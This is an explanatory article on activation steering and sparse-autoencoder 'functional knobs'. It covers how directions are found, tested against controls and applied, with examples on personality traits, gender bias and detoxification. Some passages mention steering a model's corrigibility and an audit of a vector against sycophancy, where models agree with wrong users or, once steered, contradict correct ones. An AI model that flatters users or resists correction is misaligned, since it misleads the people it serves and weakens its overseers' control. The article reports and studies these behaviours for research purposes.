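# Functional knobs in language models and their use in bias analysis and text control

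## What a functional knob is

A functional knob is a direction or feature inside a language model that can be turned up or down to shift one complex behaviour, such as how outgoing the model's answers sound, in a graded and predictable way. The term comes from Zhang, Wang and Su at Peking University. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), they looked for such features behind personality traits and suggested that similar ones could help analyse bias, control generated text and make a model's output more reliable.

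In an example about extraversion, they repeatedly asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, how it would behave in an imagined situation, varying the strength of a single internal feature each time. With the feature unchanged, the model answered that it would "engage in the activity with enthusiasm and a positive attitude". At a strength of −5 it would be "kind and respectful, while still enjoying the situation", and at +5 it would be "full of energy and enthusiasm". The two ends differ clearly, but the steps between them are less regular. At −2.5 the model proposed sharing a joke or a riddle, although one would expect that setting to make it more reserved.

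### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers, and uses the final result to assign a probability to every possible next token. An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer.

In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads a running activation and adds its own result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this activation as the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering, which means changing a model's activations along a direction while it runs without changing its weights,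 depends on this property. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at layer 14, the later layers receive it as one more term in the sum.

An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space along which some concept varies. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. Researchers therefore look for directions, since there is no reason to expect a concept such as extraversion to sit in a single coordinate.

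That search assumes some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent many concepts as directions. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a compact formulation. If *z* is an activation, then

$$z = b + \sum_j c_j v_j$$

where *b* is a constant offset, each *v<sub>j</sub>* is a direction of length one, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is the amount of concept *j* present in the activation. To measure a concept with direction *v*, one projects the activation onto it. To change the concept, one adds more or less of the same vector:

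$$\hat{c} = (z - b)\cdot v, \qquad z' = z + (c' - \hat{c})\,v$$

The second formula moves the concept from its measured amount *ĉ* to a chosen amount *c′*. Both formulas require the directions to be nearly perpendicular, so that projecting onto one direction picks up little of the others and adding one changes the others little. The formulas are only approximate for real models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the usual departures: directions drift from layer to layer, magnitudes can saturate, and directions are rarely exactly perpendicular.

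Researchers are still studying how far the hypothesis holds. Its strong form, that every concept a network uses has a linear direction, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples, including models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and the numbers used in addition along a spiral. The weak form, that some concepts have linear directions, is well supported but nearly unfalsifiable, because any concept found to lack one can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of linearity should name the model, layer, concept and dataset.

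A network trained on the game Othello shows how much the choice of concept matters. When researchers used linear classifiers to read the board from the network, classifiers that looked for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75% accurate. Classifiers that looked for "my" pieces and "your" pieces were 99% accurate, because the network represented the pieces linearly by owner rather than by color. A functional knob requires a linear representation of only one concept at one place in one model, but researchers still have to check that it exists.

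### Sparse autoencoders

Zhang and colleagues took their directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The dictionary is large because of a second conjecture, the superposition hypothesis. According to this, networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost, though not exactly, perpendicular. An SAE tries to pull these apart. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

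$$f = \sigma(z\,W_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{z} = f\,W_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

The encoder compares the activation *z* with every entry in the dictionary and produces a longer list *f*, with one number per entry. The function σ, which typically replaces negative numbers with zero, helps keep most of the numbers in *f* at zero. Each entry also has a row in the matrix *W<sub>dec</sub>*, which is a direction in the residual stream. To rebuild the activation, the decoder multiplies each row by the corresponding number in *f* and adds up the results, along with a constant. A feature is one of these entries, together with its direction and its activation value for each token.

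Training adjusts the matrices to reduce a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the feature activations, which pushes the network to represent each token with few features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The resulting features often correspond to things people have words for, but this is an empirical finding, since the loss has no term for it. The decomposition is also incomplete. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to about a third of what the model represented at that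 layer could therefore lie outside the dictionary.

In the extraversion example, the steering coefficient is a multiple of the highest activation on record for the feature, so +5 adds the feature's direction at five times that level, well above any level the feature reaches without steering. Feature activations cannot be negative, so an SAE does not define what −5 should do. Zhang and colleagues observed that, for features with a marked effect on output, subtracting the direction tends to produce the opposite trait, even though the features they retrieved are active mostly on text from one side of the opposition.

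### Four conditions

A vector and a coefficient can steer a model, but they make a functional knob only if they meet four conditions. The effect must be graded, so that each increase in the coefficient produces more of the behaviour. Control must work in both directions, so that a negative coefficient reduces the behaviour or produces its opposite. The text must stay coherent over the range in use, which rules out a neuroticism setting that makes the model repeat one anxious sentence endlessly. The effect must also be specific to the target, so an extraversion setting should not change how accurate or polite the answers are.

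Zhang and colleagues use a narrower definition. They reserve "functional knobs" for features whose effect is monotonic, meaning that it keeps moving in the same direction as the coefficient rises from −5 to +5. To identify these features, they had a second language model judge the steered answers and psychologists check its verdicts. The model was instructed to judge whether the answers were coherent and whether they showed a clear change of polarity that fit the trait. This tests coherence and control in both directions, but it is a weak test of gradedness because a feature can pass when its two extremes differ but its middle settings are out of order. Zhang and colleagues present the extraversion feature as a case of strong causal steering.

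They do not test specificity. Their personality questionnaire scores each trait only while they steer that trait's own feature, so the results cannot show whether the extraversion feature also alters agreeableness. When they did measure other behaviours, many changed. For instance, turning extraversion up lowered the model's score on managing details from 0.50 to 0.41. They take such shifts as a good sign and use the term Functional Faithfulness for the pattern in which steering one feature also shifts related behaviours, as the psychology of the trait would predict. This is reasonable to a point, because a complex trait should affect other behaviours. But personality research has linked the Big Five traits to many outcomes, so unless researchers specify in advance which behaviours should change and which should not, they can easily mistake an unwanted side effect for a faithful one.

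The four conditions do not usually occur together, so it matters that one went untested. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), Xizhe Zhang, who is not the Zhang of the personality work, measured several of these properties separately for interventions on a handful of sites inside small models. For refusing instructions, all 48 curves of effect against strength were perfectly monotonic. But when he reversed the interventions on prompts from the other side of each pair, none brought the behaviour back to where it should have been. Side effects were also common. In every run, interventions aimed at multiple-choice answers and at sentiment shifted the model's next-token probabilities on 32 unrelated prompts by more than the study's tolerance.

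These interventions were not SAE features, and the procedure that built them did not penalize side effects, so we can infer little from their failures about how often a personality feature would fail. The failures do show that a smooth response in one direction is not evidence of control in the opposite direction.

### Probes, prompts and fine-tuning

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept off a model's activations. If a linear probe can tell extraverted text from introverted text, the information is present in linear form, but the model may not use it when it writes. Lee and colleagues distinguish representation formation from representation use, and only an intervention can establish use. A knob has to change what the model writes. In the personality experiments, one feature was active on 88% of the sentences describing conscientious behaviour and on about 10% of those describing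 its opposite, so it would work fairly well as a detector. But when Zhang and colleagues steered with it, the output barely changed, and the model wrote that it would "remain calm and focused" at −5, at +5 and at every setting they tried in between.

Anyone can use a prompt to change what a model writes without access to its internals, but wording has no numerical scale for controlling the strength of the effect. "Be somewhat more outgoing" has no fixed relation to "be very outgoing", and no obvious prompt produces an equal effect in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, so its effect lasts until someone trains the model again or restores the old weights. Steering requires access to the activations but no retraining, and the user can change its strength between replies or set it to zero. Experiments on particular tasks are needed to determine whether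 a knob gives better results than a well-written prompt.

### Where the term comes from

Researchers used the word "knob" for text generators before they applied it to directions. Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür, in *Zero-Shot Controlled Generation with Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), introduced three "control knobs" for a dialogue system that worked at generation time without further training. The first multiplied the model's attention to a chosen part of its input. The second blended the outputs of two trained decoders, layer by layer. The third averaged the encoded forms of many sample sentences and attached the average to the input. Averaging questions, for example, was meant to make the system ask more questions. None of the three knobs was a direction in the residual stream, although the average over examples resembles the directions used in later work.

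Over the next three years, several groups began to add vectors directly to activations. Rimsky and colleagues published Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) in 2024. Its vector is the difference between a model's mean activations on the two sides of a set of contrastive pairs, which are texts that match in everything except the target concept. Templeton and colleagues steered with SAE features instead. When they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Setting another feature, for errors in code, to a high value made the model invent an error message for a correct program, and a strongly negative value made it predict a faulty program's output as if the fault weren't there.

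Later in 2024, Minder, Du and colleagues used the word "knob" in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* for a one-dimensional subspace in a single layer that governs whether a model answers from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training. Zhang and colleagues added the adjective "functional" in January 2026. Their conclusion lists bias analysis, controllable generation and more reliable output as applications of the framework, but their experiments cover only personality and a small pilot on individualist and collectivist values. Evidence for the three applications therefore has to come from other work.

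Bias analysis and text control also require different properties of an internal direction. Suppose that turning up a direction for gender changes a model's recommendation about a job applicant. The change is evidence of gender bias only if the direction represents gender and little else, and only if the model uses it when no one is steering. Someone who wants every reply in a formal register can tolerate a less pure direction, but needs the same setting to work on untested inputs.

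## Finding a candidate direction and testing that it changes the output

To find a direction for analysing bias or controlling text, researchers usually compare a model's activations on two groups of texts and take the direction that separates the groups. This direction is only a candidate until an intervention shows that the model's output depends on it. In the one large count available, four out of five candidates failed that test.

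### The difference of means

CAA is the simplest of these methods. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the difference in activations over a set of contrastive pairs (the lead author appears as Rimsky in the version published in 2024):

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i^{+}) - h_\ell(x_i^{-})\big)$$

*N* is the number of pairs, *x<sup>+</sup>* is a text that shows the behaviour, *x<sup>−</sup>* is its opposite, and *h<sub>ℓ</sub>* is the activation at layer *ℓ*, read at a single token.

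The pairs are multiple-choice questions with the answer filled in. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "yes" as answer A and "no" as answer B. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it, the positive text ends in "A" and the negative text in "B". Everything before the final letter is identical, so the subtraction removes most of the question's contribution. The difference between the letters remains, and averaging over the pairs cancels it only if A is the answer that shows the behaviour about as often as B is.

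When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, the texts always separated by letter. They separated by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, this separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. To choose a layer, the researchers steered at each one with coefficients of −1 and +1, using 50 held-out questions per behaviour. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

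Answer labels can distort the test of a direction as well as the search for one. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested Function Vectors, which are directions meant to make a model perform a particular task, by reassigning the output labels while keeping the task the same. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with them. This suggests that the vectors pushed towards particular output tokens rather than towards the right answer. A CAA vector built from A and B answers might do the same. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a suitable check, which fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before trying any new way of encoding the answers.

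### Weighting texts by the model's own output

A plain average gives every pair the same weight, even when the model reacts strongly to one text and hardly at all to another. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used the model's own predictions as weights in a search for a gender direction. They showed the model a sentence about a person, asked for the person's gender, and compared the probabilities of female and male words as the next token:

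$$s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male})$$

Texts with a score above 0.05 formed the female group *D<sub>F</sub>*, texts below −0.05 formed the male group, and the rest served as neutral texts. The direction is a difference between two weighted averages:

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_{x\in D_F} s_x\,(h_x-\bar h_o)}{\sum_{x\in D_F} s_x}, \qquad v = \frac{v_F}{\lVert v_F\rVert}-\frac{v_M}{\lVert v_M\rVert}$$

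Here *h̄<sub>o</sub>* is the average activation on the neutral texts, so the method measures each activation from a neutral point rather than from the origin. If the female group had only two texts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the first would get nine tenths of the weight in the average instead of half. The male vector *v<sub>M</sub>* uses the same formula, and its negative scores appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so the signs cancel.

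This gives one candidate per layer. To choose among them, Cyberey and colleagues took a separate set of prompts *D′*, projected each activation onto the candidate to get a number *p<sub>x</sub>*, and counted the cases where its sign disagreed with the model's answer:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D'|}\sum_{x\in D'} \mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(p_x)\neq\operatorname{sign}(s_x)\big]\,s_x^2}$$

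A wrong sign adds little to the error where the model was nearly neutral and a lot where it was confident. The method selects the layer with the lowest error, excluding the last 5% of layers. Projections on the chosen vectors correlated with the scores more closely than projections on a plain difference of means in six of eight models and equally well in the other two. The correlation rose from 0.84 to 0.98 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.69 to 0.88 in Qwen-7B.

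Some of this advantage is built in, because the same score supplies the weights and serves as the standard of comparison, although on different prompts. The method needs no labelled texts, and it ties the direction to the words the model is likely to produce next. However, it only works for concepts that show up in the probabilities of a few known words, which is true of gender but not of extraversion.

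### Retrieving features from a sparse autoencoder

For personality, Zhang and colleagues searched the dictionary of an SAE, which required pairs of sentences that differ in a trait and little else. They started from 100 categories of everyday situations, had three experts vote on which aspect of personality each brings out, and used a large language model to write 500 pairs for each of the five traits. Both sentences in a pair open with the same situation. On a karaoke night, for example, the extravert picks upbeat songs and gets others to join in, while the introvert watches and sings a few songs at leisure.

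To get one value per feature for a whole sentence, the researchers took the maximum over its *T* tokens, a step called max-pooling. They then compared how often each feature fired at all on the two sides:

$$F_i = \max(f_{i,1},\dots,f_{i,T}), \qquad \Delta f_i = \big|P(F_i^{pos}>0) - P(F_i^{neg}>0)\big|$$

A feature became a candidate if the counts on the two sides differed by more than 80 sentences out of 500, and if it fired on more than a fifth of the sentences on at least one side. Feature 27392 at layer 13, which they went on to use for extraversion, passes easily. In a version of the data that a language model had paraphrased, it fired on 446 of the 500 extraverted sentences and 148 of the 500 introverted ones:

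$$446 - 148 = 298 > 80, \qquad \frac{446}{500} = 0.892 > 0.2$$

The difference is 0.596 as a proportion, which is too large for chance to explain. If a feature fired at the same rate on both sides and each sentence were an independent draw, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of at most 16 sentences, and even the threshold of 80 is five times that.

Paraphrasing the sentences tested whether the features depend on particular wordings. All five features that represent the traits in the main experiments passed the thresholds again. The openness feature was the weakest, with 208 sentences against 113. But the paraphrasing model was instructed to preserve the contrast between high and low scorers, so words close to the trait probably remained in some form. For example, feature 27392 often fires most strongly on "energy", "enthusiasm", "lively" and "joy", and a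 paraphrase of an extraverted sentence would need similar words.

Max-pooling also ignores how many tokens in a sentence a feature fires on. The conscientiousness feature is most active on full stops, which were among its three strongest tokens in 99.7% of the positive sentences where it fired. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model summarizing the sentence at its end. That is plausible, but the retrieval statistic would be the same for a feature that fires on one punctuation mark and a feature that fires on every relevant word.

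### From detecting a trait to producing it

A large difference in firing does not predict a large effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues give three features that they took from retrieval and then steered from −5 to +5:

| Feature | Trait | Fires on high-trait sentences | Fires on low-trait sentences | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, 29594 | Extraversion | 93.4% | 25.8% | Clear change in tone |
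| Layer 9, 17799 | Openness | 97.6% | 18.2% | Slightly richer wording |
| Layer 23, 7508 | Conscientiousness | 88.4% | 9.6% | Almost none |

The extraversion feature, which produced the party-like answers quoted earlier, has the smallest gap of the three but the strongest effect. The conscientiousness feature, the good detector described earlier, left the answers almost unchanged, even though its gap is 79 percentage points and its average activation is almost 14 times higher on conscientious sentences. A search that ranked features by firing would have put it ahead of the extraversion feature.

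How often this happens can be worked out from a check on 723 candidates. Three psychologists looked at the steered answers, settled their disagreements by discussion, and accepted 138 features, or 19%. A language model judged the same candidates and kept 286. Only 103 features were on both lists, which gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{103}{286} = 36\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{103}{138} = 75\%$$

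The model accepted three quarters of the features that the psychologists accepted. But the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the features it accepted, even though it was instructed to reject a feature when unsure. It agreed with the psychologists on 70% of the candidates, while rejecting every candidate would have given 81% agreement.

Zhang and colleagues cite the judge's recall of 74.64% as evidence that language models are effective assistants for this work. The judge is useful as a first filter, since people would have to read 286 sets of answers instead of 723, though they would lose 35 good features. It is too unreliable for a fully automated search. If such a search reported 286 personality knobs, about 183 of them would not work, and nobody could tell which ones from the judge's output. The psychologists are also an imperfect standard. Before discussion, their agreement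 measured by Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 0.74 and was only 0.63 for conscientiousness.

### Input features and output features

Predicting which features can steer a model before generating and judging any answers would save compute. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed two scores for this. Both use the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's final matrix to see which tokens the direction would favor if it reached the output unchanged. For each feature, they kept the top 20 tokens in a list called *ℓ*.

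The input score asks whether the feature fires on those same tokens. If *T* is the set of tokens on which it fires most strongly across a collection of sentences, then

$$S_{in} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turned the feature up by a large factor, and found the token *ℓ\** from the list that now ranked highest among the possible next tokens. With *r* for its rank, *p* for its probability and |*V*| for the size of the vocabulary, the score is

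$$P = \left(1-\frac{r(\ell^*)}{|V|}\right)p(\ell^*), \qquad S_{out} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Few features are strongly connected to the neutral opening, so *P* is normally close to zero without steering. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model's next word comes from the feature's list. Computing the score takes a single pass through the model and no data about the concept.

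Two features from Gemma 2 2B show the difference. One at layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. At moderate strength, it changed the text without introducing the concept. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for hair at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model continued a sentence with a girl whose hair was a mess.

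Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to make the model produce neighbouring words instead of the concept, as when a feature for "contact" made it write about lenses.

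They then generated 50 short texts per feature and counted how many tokens from the feature's list appeared in each. The average rose from about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens per text with all features included to 1.1 to 1.4 with only those that had an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Layer depth alone explains part of the gain, since features from later layers averaged about 0.8 before any filtering.

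The result is somewhat expected because the filter and the test measure similar things. The output score measures whether a feature's words become likely as the next token, and generation success counts the same words over the next 20 tokens. The filtered features also did better on AxBench, which provides better evidence because a language model rates the text on concept, fluency and relevance.

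Personality traits fit this scheme badly because a model can sound outgoing in more ways than a list of 20 tokens can cover. The five features that Zhang and colleagues used lie between layers 6 and 13 of a 32-layer model, in the first half, where Arad and colleagues found almost no output features. The conscientiousness feature that failed lies at layer 23. The two studies used different models and SAEs, so these results don't contradict each other, but they do suggest that an early feature can steer by changing what later layers compute, without directly favouring any particular word. A low output score is therefore a poor reason to discard a candidate for a complex trait, although a high score is still a good reason to try a feature.

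### Looking for groups of features

A single feature may also capture only part of a broad concept, because SAEs often divide such a concept among several similar features, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, one feature may fire on insults and another on swearing. If the first fires much more often in the search data, it may rank far above the second, even though both push the model towards toxic text.

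Many methods steer with the hundred or more features that have the highest statistical scores. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, showed that this misses better sets. As they raised the number of features from 100 to 1,500, steering improved at first and then levelled off or got worse. In another experiment, they kept the top 50 features and drew 50 more at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the top 100.

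Their remedy, neighbour-integrated feature selection, works down the ranking. It puts each high-ranking feature into a core set and adds the features whose directions are most similar to it, searching a pool larger than the final set. It stops when the two sets together reach the planned size. A neighbour *i* then gets a reduced weight, which depends on its closest match in the core set *C*:

$$\bar Z_i' = \bar Z_i \cdot \max_{j\in C}\cos(f_i,f_j)$$

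*Z̄<sub>i</sub>* is the neighbour's average activation, which sets the neighbour's strength in the original method. On Llama 2 7B, the share of successfully detoxified texts rose from 80.80% to 85.30% when features were ranked by differences in mean activation, and from 76.55% to 77.83% when they were ranked by mutual information. On Gemma 2 2B, the share was almost unchanged with the mean-activation ranking (73.77% against 73.79%) and rose four points with the mutual-information ranking. Selecting ten times as many features by the old ranking made detoxification worse with all four rankings tested, so the choice of neighbours matters.

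Features with similar directions can have different meanings, though. On Gemma, Liu and colleagues added a feature about programming errors as a neighbour of a core feature about differing perspectives in relationships. The cosine between their directions was 0.44. (The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.) Liu and colleagues do not test each feature by intervention before adding it. That matters little for detoxifying text, but it makes the combined direction hard to interpret in bias analysis.

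### Checking a label against the whole range

Researchers usually name an SAE feature after the texts on which it fires most strongly, then confirm the name by steering once at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that this single steering test covers one cell of a grid. The columns are steering coefficients, and the rows are the feature alone, several features together, and random directions that distort the residual stream by the same amount.

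One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it fires when the model says that it has no thoughts or emotions. The researchers steered it while asking questions such as whether the model is sentient, with 96 answers at each setting:

| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

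The disclaimers became rarer with both positive and negative coefficients. If the label described the feature's effect, a positive coefficient would have kept the disclaimers or added more. At +500, the model began to speak as a contemplative philosopher, pondering the nature of thought. Testing only at −500 would have supported the label.

This example is harder to interpret because steering degraded the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. A feature in Gemma 2 2B gives a clearer example, because vocabulary stayed as varied as before. It too had a disclaimer label, but at −200 the model used a collective "we" in every answer, up from 5.6%, while disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. It is unknown how common such switches are. A screen of 50 Qwen features found one possible case, which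 Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen rejected on inspection, and the rule they used would also have missed the disclaimer feature.

The row for joint steering shows why a weak effect from one feature can be misleading. Three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder are nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.02 and 0.24. Suppressing any one of them at −500 left recipes and repair instructions intact. In 7 of 72 texts, suppressing all three left the outline of a recipe with codes such as "Vc. 100+" where the quantities should be. This happened in none of 360 texts when the researchers suppressed five other sets of three features. Apparently, when only one of the three features was suppressed, the other two compensated for it.

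To test whether the size of the push alone explained the effect, the researchers pushed the residual stream equally far in 50 random directions. Only 6 of 2,400 texts showed the same pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, suppressing a single feature damaged text about as much as suppressing three together when the distortion was matched, so the extra damage from joint suppression in that model could be due to the size of the distortion alone.

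These experiments also show that common coherence detectors can miss degraded text. The detectors look for very short outputs or for loops, such as one word six times in a row. In several settings they found no failures even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of its normal level. A candidate can therefore seem to meet the coherence condition while the model repeats a few phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend measuring lexical diversity at every coefficient, though they have not yet compared their thresholds with human ratings.

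### Random directions and harder controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes what the model writes, so the effect of a candidate direction means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is a random vector of the same length, which will be almost perpendicular to the candidate in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the random vector has a similar effect, the candidate's meaning cannot be the reason.

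Steering with a random direction can change the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models plan stories, one random direction lowered the rate of an outcome labelled SOCIAL by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. Compared with the random direction at the higher strength, the direction under test raised the rate by 33.9 points and lowered it by 24.9 when reversed. A single random direction may be atypical, so the 50 used in the steering-grid experiment make a stronger control.

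Outperforming random directions, even many of them, may be too weak a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* compared a Function Vector with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the vector for the right task had a normalised effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, its effect was 0.54, well above the 0.18 of a random direction but below the 0.61 to 0.67 of three structured comparison directions. Comparing the vector only with the random direction would have made it look specific to its task.

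Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, built an audit around this problem. They begin by changing what the controls have in common. Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so they match the disturbance itself:

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here, *κ* is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, averaged over neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour the researchers wanted to change. They adjusted each direction's coefficient until *κ* lay between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at that behaviour.

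They applied the audit to a CAA vector against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. The vector raised the average score for the desired answer by 4.23. They compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds. Some were fully random. Others were random within the eight dimensions where activations vary most. For the hardest control, they rebuilt the CAA vector after flipping the labels of randomly chosen pairs, which should remove the concept and keep everything else about the data:

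| Control | 95th percentile of effect | Controls above 4.23 | Corrected p-value | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Random in main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The threshold was 0.01, so the vector passed against the first two controls and failed against shuffled labels. The last column suggests that it failed because some of the shuffled vectors were still related to the concept, even though their labels were random. A quarter of them pointed largely the same way as the original vector, and all four that beat it had a cosine similarity to it above 0.8.

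This happens when the differences within pairs mostly lie along one line. Flipping some of them then gives another vector along that line, pointing one way or the other. Luo and colleagues estimate the spread of the cosines from the pair differences *d<sub>i</sub>* and their average direction *u*:

$$\mathrm{sd}(\cos) \approx A = \frac{\operatorname{rms}_i(d_i\cdot u)}{\operatorname{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

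Here, rms means root mean square. For this vector, *A* was 0.61 and the measured spread was 0.58. The formula does not include the number of pairs, so collecting more pairs will not reduce the control's spread. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the spread was at least 0.44. Failing to beat shuffled labels is therefore weaker evidence against a vector than it seems, and the researchers advise reporting the cosines alongside the p-value.

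The fully random directions produced 26.5% of the CAA vector's effect on average, and directions whose cosine with that vector was only about 0.3 produced 73%. A candidate that beats random directions therefore points roughly the right way, but it may not be the best direction for the concept. These figures describe one behaviour at one layer of one model. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), CAA vectors did substantially better than random, label-shuffled and KL-matched controls across four models and seven behaviours, so the failure in Qwen does not hold generally.

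### Tests a candidate should pass

After the search, a candidate direction should be tested on fresh data. Raj chose each layer and coefficient on one part of the data, froze them, and did not choose again if the next test failed. Gains in behaviour carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the selection data and the final test. Claims about side effects carried over less reliably. Only 37.5% of the settings carried over when they also had to keep losses on three general benchmarks within one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when the limit was three points.

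His final test drew on the same datasets as the search, and data from a new source is a harder test. Luo and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with 1,024 factual claims from another collection. Preference for the right answer rose in one of three models, and accuracy did not reliably improve in any of them.

With the setting frozen, a researcher should try several coefficients on both sides of zero, measure lexical diversity at each, and read a sample of the text. Applying the exact reverse of the direction is an easy and informative test. For the Qwen sycophancy vector, the original direction changed the score by +4.23 and its reverse changed it by −3.90. A general disturbance would not produce nearly equal changes in opposite directions.

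Researchers should apply the same coefficients to control directions matched for how much they disturb the model. These controls should include random directions, directions for other concepts, and vectors computed from shuffled labels, reported with their cosine similarity to the candidate. The number of random directions limits how strong the claim can be. With 19, the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 20, even if none of them has a larger effect than the candidate. Luo and colleagues found that even 100 random directions were too few for three comparisons at the 0.01 level.

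Prompts can also separate the intended concept from a similar one. A vector against sycophancy should make a model correct users who are wrong and still agree with users who are right. Luo and colleagues wrote 64 factual questions, each in one version where the user is wrong and one where the user is right, and scored two models in two ways. Steering improved the score with mistaken users in all four cases but lowered the score with correct users in three. In those three cases, steering seems to have made the model contradict people. Testing only with mistaken users, the natural choice for sycophancy, would have made all four cases look like successes.

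A candidate direction may fail the test because it is a bad candidate or because the test is too strict for any direction to pass. Researchers need a control to tell which. Luo and colleagues ran their test on vectors that make a model continue English text in French, an effect that is easy to see, and the vectors passed every part in both models.

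## Applying a direction and choosing its strength

After a direction passes its tests, a researcher must still decide how to use it to change the activation, at which points in the model, and how strongly. Depending on these choices, the same direction can have a useful effect, have no effect, or turn the text into nonsense.

### Four operations

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, *h* = (2, 1), and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The component of *h* along *v*, the measured amount of the concept, is

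$$v\cdot h = 0.6\times 2 + 0.8\times 1 = 2$$

The simplest operation, which CAA uses, adds a multiple of the direction to the activation. With a coefficient of 3, the component rises from 2 to 5:

$$h' = h + \alpha v = (2,1) + 3\,(0.6,0.8) = (3.8,\ 3.4)$$

Removal, or directional ablation, subtracts the component and leaves the part of the activation that is perpendicular to *v*:

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v = (2,1) - 2\,(0.6,0.8) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$$

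The formula given earlier for moving a concept to a chosen amount sets the component to a fixed value *c*. For *c* = −6,

$$h' = h + (c - v\cdot h)\,v = (2,1) - 8\,(0.6,0.8) = (-2.8,\ -5.4)$$

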